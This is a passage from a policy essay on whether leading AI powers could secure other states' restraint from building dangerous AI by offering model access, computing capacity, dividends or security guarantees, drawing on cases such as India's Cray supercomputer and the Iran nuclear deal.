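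The United States was recruiting too. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after a summit in June, including the European Union. Another 34 countries joined the United States in a statement supporting AI and growth. Neither side made membership conditional on giving up dangerous AI. The two powers were competing for customers and partners, and such a condition would have given countries a reason to choose the other.

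The Chinese offer is strongest on price. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026 at about a seventh of the price of Claude Opus 4.7, and the US government's testing centre judged them about eight months behind the American frontier. Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, rose from under 2% in October 2024 to over 45% in April 2026, according to ORF Middle East. These figures probably overstate China's share among governments and large companies, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers looking for good value. Even so, Singapore, a close American partner, builds its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen.

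Free models do not make a country independent. ORF Middle East notes that publishing a model's weights does not reveal its training data, so a user cannot rule out hidden biases or backdoors. It also expects American agencies to scrutinise companies that rely heavily on Chinese models, as they did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Beijing can also restrict exports. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. A laggard may therefore want both suppliers, and a leader that asks for exclusivity has to compensate it for giving up the other.

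This competition determines how much restraint the United States can obtain. If an American model is worth only 20 a year more to a ministry than a free Chinese one, the ministry will switch to the Chinese one rather than accept a limit that costs it more than 20 a year. The United States could raise the benefit by improving its model or adding computing capacity, but not by withholding what China gives away. A joint condition, like the nuclear suppliers' insistence on inspections, would change the calculation for both countries, but in 2026 neither showed any sign of wanting one.

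### Assured access

The proposal closest to a true bargain came out of a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held on 17 June, five days after the directive. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, suggests that the United States could offer assured access to frontier AI "in exchange for safety and security commitments". It says the American lead gives the country a "narrow—and likely diminishing—window" to influence how AI spreads.

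In the memo's reasoning, most governments do not expect to build everything themselves. They want to be able to act on their own interests, so they combine guaranteed access to foreign systems with some domestic capacity in case that access fails. For many purposes they can use models that are merely good enough, including free ones, but they may still want the best available for a few demanding tasks. The United States could sell access to those models. It could do so for longer if the leading laboratories pull away from everyone else, and for less time if open models keep up. The memo leaves open which will happen.

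It lists three obstacles. The first is trust, since many governments do not regard the United States as a reliable long-term partner. In the earlier model, suppose that the leader renews access perfectly, but that each year there is a 10% chance it will end access for good while the laggard remains bound by its promise. This risk reduces the expected benefit exactly as if the benefit itself shrank by 10% a year. The first-year benefit needed to secure a permanent promise rises from 1c to 1.9c, where c is the yearly cost of restraint, so even a very good AI model loses nearly half its value as an inducement.

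Without trust, the workshop's participants thought, assurances matter less than mutual leverage. This creates the second obstacle, because the bargain looks workable mainly with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. A poorer state with neither has no way to punish a broken promise. Leverage may also be a "depreciating asset", because a country may be able to threaten to withhold a resource only once before its customers look elsewhere. In an assured-access deal, the laggard's means of enforcement can therefore lose value along with the leader's offer.

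The third obstacle is that many governments do not much fear the risks the United States would ask them to help prevent. They worry about jobs, dependence and foreign companies extracting their data, and regard catastrophic misuse or loss of control as remote. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the UN's first dialogue on AI governance in July, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. A state that sees no danger expects no safety benefit from its own restraint, so the inducement has to make up for everything it gives up.

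According to the memo, this could change if powerful models spread and attacks on critical infrastructure became common. Laggards would then value a safety commitment more. But by then the dangerous capability would be widely available, so a promise not to develop it would be worth less to the leader. The leader might do better to offer access to the newest defensive models, which governments were already lobbying for in the spring of 2026. But a model that finds flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers, which is why Washington was restricting such models.

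The workshop also doubted that the US government had the capacity to run such a scheme. The government's lending and export agencies are hard to use for this purpose. Philanthropic organisations had begun to arrange access for particular countries themselves, but they cannot promise that the commerce secretary will not interrupt it.

### How much these cases can prove

The table compares the episodes in which a state received or sought something for its own use. It omits Britain's testing arrangement because that arrangement concerned oversight.

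| Episode | What the supplier asked for | Closest substitute | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray for India, 1987 | Limits on the use of one machine | Param, about four years after the deal | Kept the limits, built its own machines, tested nuclear weapons in 1998 |
| Computers for Russia, 1996 | A signature on the test ban, in Russia's account only | Commercial machines, bought in the month it signed | Signed and kept the ban |
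| Chips for China, 2025–26 | Revenue, and later civilian use | Chinese chips, already available but slower | Limited its own purchases |
| Chips for the Gulf, 2023–25 | Security, investment and distance from Chinese suppliers | Chinese chips | Accepted, and kept training models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Nothing comparable | Open models, some months behind | Lobbied for access and backed national projects |

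No laggard in these episodes gave up building a specified kind of AI or computer in exchange for access. The test ban was a lasting restraint, but it lasted even though the supposed inducement never arrived. The episodes therefore provide little direct evidence about the staying condition and more about how laggards behave while they negotiate. India, Russia, China and the Emirates all kept or found an alternative, even when the supplier was delivering. A leader that wants a state to give up its alternatives would be asking for something these suppliers did not get and mostly did not request.

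The best-documented success is the guarding of India's first Cray supercomputer. The supplier could enforce limits on its use because it controlled a single machine in one building. The limits didn't cover India's own computers, however, and India did the forbidden work on those. API access gives a developer similar control over how customers use a model, but the developer has no control once they download it.

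The cases are too few and too uneven to estimate how often such offers work. Failures are probably over-represented, because disputes lead to hearings, prosecutions and newspaper stories, while a country that quietly accepted conditions and kept them leaves little record. The United States was almost always the supplier, so the effects of its frequent policy changes are hard to separate from those of the technology. Nobody knows what India would have built if the United States had sold it the XMP-24, or whether Russia would have refused to sign if it had known that its licences would fail.

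Supercomputers also became obsolete more slowly than AI models do, and for several years a Cray was clearly better than anything India could make. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted only weeks. In an informative test, a state would accept a limit on its own AI development, receive renewed access for several years and then decide whether to stay in the agreement. No government had offered those terms by December 2026.

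## Ways to make the offer last or the restraint shorter

The most obvious cure for a wasting inducement is renewed AI access in exchange for a limit on AI development, though no government has yet offered this. Other remedies replace AI access with something that loses value more slowly, or shorten or lighten the laggard's promise. A few rely mainly on penalties. A remedy that persuades the laggard to sign may still fail the staying condition, and it may require more than the leader will keep providing.

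### Access that moves with the frontier

Under renewed access, the leader promises access to every model older than a certain age, so the offer improves as the frontier advances. O'Keefe's subsidised access and the assured access discussed at Stanford could both take this form. Stafford and Trager's deal, in which the leader hands over one older discovery for each new one, works similarly.

The promised models must be newer than the open-weight ones. If open-weight models stay four months behind the frontier, a promise of all models older than six months is worth nothing, while a promise of all models older than one month gives a steady three-month lead. In the illustrative model, a state that is free to leave then stays as long as that lead is worth at least c a year, where c is the yearly value of what the state gives up through restraint.

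Choosing the age is difficult because the lag between open and closed models keeps changing. If a leader had promised every model older than 90 days in the autumn of 2026, the promised models would at first have been worse than a free one. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from 64 days earlier when its weights came out on 4 November, which put the promised models almost a month behind it. By 3 December nobody had released a better open model, and the promised models were three days ahead. The leader could instead promise to stay a set distance ahead of the best open-weight model. That would protect the laggard's benefit, but a company outside the agreement could force the leader to hand over newer systems by publishing the weights of a better model.

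Promising newer models is also more dangerous. Anthropic's chosen defenders had advanced hacking ability about five months before an open-weight model matched it. Under a one-month rule, every member government would have had it four months before anyone could download it, including governments that had just promised not to build such tools. Dennis and colleagues suggest "structured access", in which people use a model through an API that limits how far they can change its behaviour. The leader keeps the weights and can block dangerous uses. But the governments that lobbied for Anthropic's model in 2026 wanted it for its hacking ability, so they would have valued it much less with that ability blocked.

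API access also leaves the laggard exposed to a cut-off. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) warn that foreign providers can restrict, degrade or end service to middle-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers". They don't trust open models to fill the gap, because they expect security agencies to press for an end to open releases once the models become dangerous enough. If open releases ended, free models would fall further behind and renewed access would be worth more.

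They argue that the bridge powers would do best to pool their computing power, researchers and data and build frontier models themselves. They project that by 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computing cluster behind it $20.6 billion, which is too much for most such countries alone but perhaps not for several together. The more realistic this plan looks, the more a leader would have to offer these countries not to build frontier models.

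Even a well-designed promise depends on the leader continuing to deliver. Dennis and colleagues think benefit sharing will probably need commitment and accountability mechanisms, but do not design any. A leader could, for instance, deposit each model with a neutral body that releases it after the agreed delay. The leader would have to trust that body with its most valuable secrets, and a laggard that received the weights could leave the agreement and keep them.

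### Computing capacity, electricity and money

Dennis and colleagues sort what a leader could share into three groups: the resources for developing AI (computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. The money and some of the resources can keep their value longer than any model.

At the growth rate that Epoch AI found, a donated set of chips keeps only about 44% of its share of the world's computing power each year. A promised fixed share of the leader's new capacity would not shrink like this. If the leader delivers the capacity through the cloud, it can also withdraw it, so the laggard has something to lose by leaving. Dennis and colleagues describe how several states could pool capacity in a shared centre, as European countries did for particle physics at CERN, or how a government could subsidise cloud services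 for particular users. Cloud companies could also classify what customers run, which would help the leader check that nobody was using the donated capacity to train a forbidden model.

Chips on the laggard's own soil are harder to take back. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would stop a chip from working unless several parties kept renewing its licence. They cite an estimate that locks able to withstand a hostile government would take two to five years to develop. A laggard that accepted them would be letting foreign parties shut down the machines that run its hospitals and tax offices, and China summoned Nvidia in 2025 over the mere suspicion of hidden controls.

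Computing power is a good inducement because it is scarce, but scarcity also makes it hard to give away, since the leader's own companies want the same chips. Dennis and colleagues add that computing power is of limited use to a country that lacks engineers, data or a reliable power supply.

Electricity and internet connections last for decades and carry little risk. Only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, so there is plenty to build. However, a state that leaves the agreement keeps its power stations and cables, so these, like know-how, give it no reason to stay. A leader that wanted to keep some influence could pay for fuel or maintenance each year, much as the United States sent oil to North Korea.

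Shares in AI companies could become more valuable as the frontier advances. Under the proposed AI Growth Bond, a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends. Dennis and colleagues suggest an international version. They also discuss the Windfall Clause, under which companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world economic output.

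If a member state's dividends are worth 0.55c in the first year and grow by 5% a year, they will not cover the yearly cost of restraint until the fourteenth year. The state would still sign, and would stay even if it were free to leave, because at every date its future dividends are worth at least the 10c that permanent restraint costs. This is Ray's pattern of late rewards. The arrangement works only if the state forfeits the dividends by leaving, so a trust would have to hold the shares. A state that owned the shares outright could leave and keep them, or sell them the day after it signed.

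Late rewards again depend on someone keeping a promise. Dennis and colleagues doubt that companies will volunteer to give away profits, since doing so may conflict with their duties to shareholders. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned the rest to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the arrangement. Governments could tax AI profits instead, though their record on aid is poor. The dividends may also lose value for the same reason that access does. If free models are good enough for most customers, AI companies may earn much less than their investors expect.

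### Defensive tools and security guarantees

Governments need new defensive tools whenever attackers get better ones, so a continuing supply stays useful to them. Dennis and colleagues mention software that finds security flaws and systems that detect dangerous disease outbreaks in public health data. They compare sharing such tools to how the United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions.

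The comparison also suggests why defensive tools may give the leader little leverage. The United States shares its tracking data because a collision in orbit would endanger its own satellites too. A leader would likewise suffer if an epidemic started in a laggard state or hackers broke into its banks. It would therefore hesitate to cut off a state that broke its promise, and the state would know this. The leader could more credibly threaten to withhold the earliest access, which competing governments want most.

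Security guarantees do not lose value as AI improves, and a state can lose its guarantee by leaving the bargain. They therefore meet the staying condition as long as the guarantor is believable. According to Onderco, they helped reconcile America's European allies to a permanent NPT.

Only part of a security guarantee may count as an exclusive benefit. Japan and the members of NATO already have American protection, so an AI agreement would add nothing unless Washington credibly threatened to withdraw protection from allies that refused to sign. States outside these alliances often do not want a foreign protector, and the guarantor may one day have to fight. A promise not to attack or sabotage a country would be less burdensome and could be made to rivals as well as friends. But a laggard that expects the leader to become much stronger will doubt that promise most, since nobody could then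 enforce it.

### Shorter promises

Negotiators could shorten the restraint instead of making the benefit last as long as the restraint. The table uses the illustrative model with r at 0.25 and d at 0.9. The second column gives the smallest first-year benefit that would persuade a state to accept a binding term of each length. The last column gives the one-off penalty that would be enough to keep a state that receives this benefit from leaving early, even at the moment when leaving would save it most.

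| Length of term | First-year benefit needed to sign | Penalty needed to prevent early exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1c | none |
| 2 years | 1.6c | 0.6c |
| 3 years | 2.1c | 1.2c |
| 5 years | 3.2c | 2.5c |
| 10 years | 5.0c | 5.3c |
| Permanent | 7.75c | 10c |

A three-year promise requires the leader to offer a little over a quarter of the first-year benefit that a permanent one does. The penalty for leaving matters as much as the length of the promise. Without a penalty, a state would need a first-year benefit of 16c to stay for three years. A penalty of 1.2c is still large, but damage to a country's reputation and trade could plausibly reach it. A penalty of 10c would probably require sanctions that last for decades.

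Renewing the short promise for ever would save the leader nothing overall. The laggard gives up the same amount each year, so its benefits must still add up to 10c in today's terms. The leader does gain by spreading out the payments and being able to stop if the danger passes. Each renewal also brings a new package while the laggard is still deciding whether to continue. But the laggard can ask for more at each renewal, and probably will, because building the forbidden system gets cheaper between negotiations.

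Finke recommends an initial term of five years for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke imagines NATO members and China as the signatories. He does not discuss inducements because he is concerned with when it will be safe to resume development.

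A term of this kind is easy to verify because it depends only on the date, but Finke rates it poorly on accuracy, meaning how well it captures whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate condition, but it is harder to establish. He cites a system whose developers paid testers to attack it. In 3,000 hours, no tester drew out harmful answers on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An agreement that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

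An expiry date also changes behaviour before it arrives. Finke expects that developers confident the limits will lapse would spend the remaining time preparing to expand, and that interested groups would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. The Washington Naval Treaty had a minimum term of about 14 years, and notice from any one party could end it for all of them once that term was up. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936, the earliest date its terms allowed.

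Finke would also let a state withdraw at four months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events required it. This would protect a signatory that sees an outsider catching up, but the five-year term would then not bind states as the table assumes. A state that received 3.2c in the first year would get only 0.8c in the second, and could leave as soon as its benefit fell below its costs.

### The expiry dates in the Iran deal

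The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, combined temporary limits with staged rewards. The cap on the number of centrifuges was to last ten years, and the caps on enrichment and the uranium stockpile fifteen. Inspectors were to monitor centrifuge production for twenty years and the supply of uranium ore for twenty-five. Iran also promised never to seek nuclear weapons.

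In return, the other parties lifted many sanctions in January 2016 and planned to lift more later. The most important dates were 18 October 2023, known as Transition Day, and 18 October 2025, when all remaining UN and EU sanctions should have ended, according to the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement*.

Iran never received the later rewards. President Trump gave the expiry dates as one of his reasons for leaving the deal and restoring American sanctions in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. On Transition Day the EU kept its sanctions because Iran was not complying. Talks to revive the deal failed, as Business Recorder's *Premature end to Iran nuclear deal after reimposed UN sanctions* recounts, and in August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered "snapback", a procedure for restoring UN sanctions. The sanctions returned on 28 September, three weeks before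 the procedure would have expired.

On 18 October 2025 Iran declared that the ten-year period was over and that the restrictions on its nuclear programme had ended with it (Iran Watch, *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*, 2025; Oelofse, *Iran says it's no longer bound by nuclear deal limits*, 2025). Iran relied on the end date of the UN resolution that endorsed the deal, but the deal itself had set several of those limits to last five to fifteen years longer. Even a detailed timetable therefore left room for a dispute about when the restraint ended.

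The Iran deal broke down before most of its expiry dates arrived, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a term runs out, but better evidence of how expiry dates affect the parties beforehand. Iran could accept the limits more easily because they would expire, but this also let American opponents argue that Washington was getting only a delay. The approaching expiry of snapback gave the Europeans a reason to reimpose sanctions on Iran while they still could. An AI agreement lasting three to five years would face both problems much sooner.

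The American withdrawal matters more for the staying condition. Sanctions relief does not lose value with age as an AI model does, since a country can keep trading each year. Iran lost the benefit because the United States stopped providing it.

The United States kept more control when it negotiated with Iran again after the war that began in February 2026. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported in June that under the memorandum Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026) noted that the two sides left the main nuclear questions to two months of talks. Washington has leverage because it can end a waiver at any time, but this gives Tehran very little assurance.

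### Limits that move

An agreement can last indefinitely while its members change what it forbids. Most proposals limit the number of operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* found suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ and a general expectation that members would revise them. Under one proposal, members would review the limit at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler recommend revisions as often as every couple of months.

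The direction of the revisions determines whether a laggard will stay. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, their limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two. By the third year, a single chip would exceed the limit. At the faster rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, this point would come within two years. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual machines, and the burden on the laggard would keep growing.

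For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods. If the ban worked, the limits could stay where they are and the burden on the laggard would stop growing. But a ban on research is harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

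Alternatively, the limit could rise gradually as the parties meet agreed conditions, as Finke imagines. A rule could also tie the laggard's limit to the frontier, for example by letting it train models with up to a tenth of the computing power of the largest run so far. The laggard would then give up only the newest capabilities, and its costs would not build up as the frontier advanced. Combined with renewed access, this would keep both sides of the staying condition steady, because the benefit and the limit would rise together.

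A rising limit delays each dangerous capability but doesn't prevent any of them. That is acceptable if the leader mainly fears what the next generation of systems might do. If it fears a fixed danger, such as automated hacking, it gets only a delay, though a permanent ban may not achieve much more when models are freely available. The political objection is harder to answer, because a limit tied to the frontier keeps the laggard behind for as long as the agreement lasts. Many states without nuclear weapons resented a similar permanent division in the 1960s.

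### Stopping the leaders too

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement that would apply the same restraint to those ahead in AI and those behind. MIRI is an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Under the draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The restrictions would remain until the parties judged it safe to lift them.

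States without frontier AI could keep using existing models and buy AI chips. Under the draft agreement, chip sales between members would be approved by default and sales to outsiders refused by default. Members could train small models freely, and larger ones below the limit with approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The agreement could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Members of its Executive Council would fund its budget.

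The smaller members would have little say, however. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, and the two could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, which the council could ignore. These members would not automatically gain access to models they had not trained.

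If frontier development halts, the leaders will have no new models to share. A promise to share every model older than one month would cover the same models year after year, and open-weight developers have already published many of the older ones. A laggard would therefore have to join mainly because it feared superintelligence, because the leaders had stopped too, or because it wanted to avoid penalties.

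The halt would also make existing models lose value more slowly. If no company could train a stronger open-weight model, the best closed models from before the halt would stay ahead of the free ones. A leader could then offer permanent use of them, and r would be close to 1 even for a fixed package. Scher and colleagues do not propose this, and it would work only if the ban on research held, since better methods would let developers get more out of smaller training runs.

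If a government shares MIRI's view that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, fear of that danger is a strong reason to join a general halt, but many governments do not share that view. Reciprocity may persuade more of them, because part of the disadvantage of restraint is watching rivals build what a government has renounced, and a general halt removes that part. Members would still be unequal, since the United States and China would keep most of the world's chips and the strongest existing models.

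Penalties are the main reason states would stay in the agreement. A state would have to give twelve months' notice to leave, and during that time surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it then worked towards superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. If these measures would harm a state by at least c a year, it would stay without any inducement.

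Outsiders would also be denied chips and face attack if they pursued superintelligence, so refusing to sign would have serious drawbacks. This reduces the inducement needed to get them to sign, but it also makes the agreement look more like an ultimatum than a bargain.

The penalties depend on control of the hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds. MIRI argues in a separate post that a coalition controlling chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter non-signatories without every country joining. China's growing chip industry weakens this control unless China is a member, and a new way to build AI with fewer chips would weaken it further.

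Enforcement would also need the United States and China to agree. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. That would give the two leaders some time to recruit other states, but not decades. Scher and colleagues, whose paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and note that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the NPT.

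### The case against trading access

Some arguments count against trading access at all. If markets will spread AI anyway, the leader would do better to spend on monitoring and enforcement, and to help poor countries without conditions. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately on low-risk help such as internet infrastructure and AI applications for health or farming. They also warn that powerful states may use conditional sharing to coerce weaker ones. Under the Kyoto Protocol, for example, some green technology transfers came with intellectual property terms that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology.

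The opposite objection is that sharing spreads capable systems too widely, and some forms of it cannot be undone if a problem appears. Sharing also helps more developers compete at the frontier, where pressure to release products quickly may lead them to cut safety testing. Dennis and colleagues say these harms could outweigh the benefits. The studies of nuclear assistance by Fuhrmann and Kroenig give this worry some support.

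The objections that an offered model is redundant and that it is dangerous cannot both be strong for the same model at the same time. A model whose equal is already free to download is redundant as an offer but adds little danger, while a model whose equal nobody else can get is valuable and may be dangerous. With a lag of four months, the models worth trading are those less than four months old, and developers have had the least time to discover their risks. Money, protection, and computing time with checks on its use avoid this problem better than models do.

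Supporters of a trade can reply that a laggard refused access may still grow stronger, by building its own systems with less oversight or turning to a supplier that asks for no restraint. This argument is strongest for states that could soon reach the frontier, perhaps together, as the bridge powers might. A state too far behind to compete would often hold back without an offer, as it does in Stafford and Trager's model when ordinary AI is not very valuable. Giving it access would gain the leader no additional restraint, though the help might still be worth giving for other reasons.
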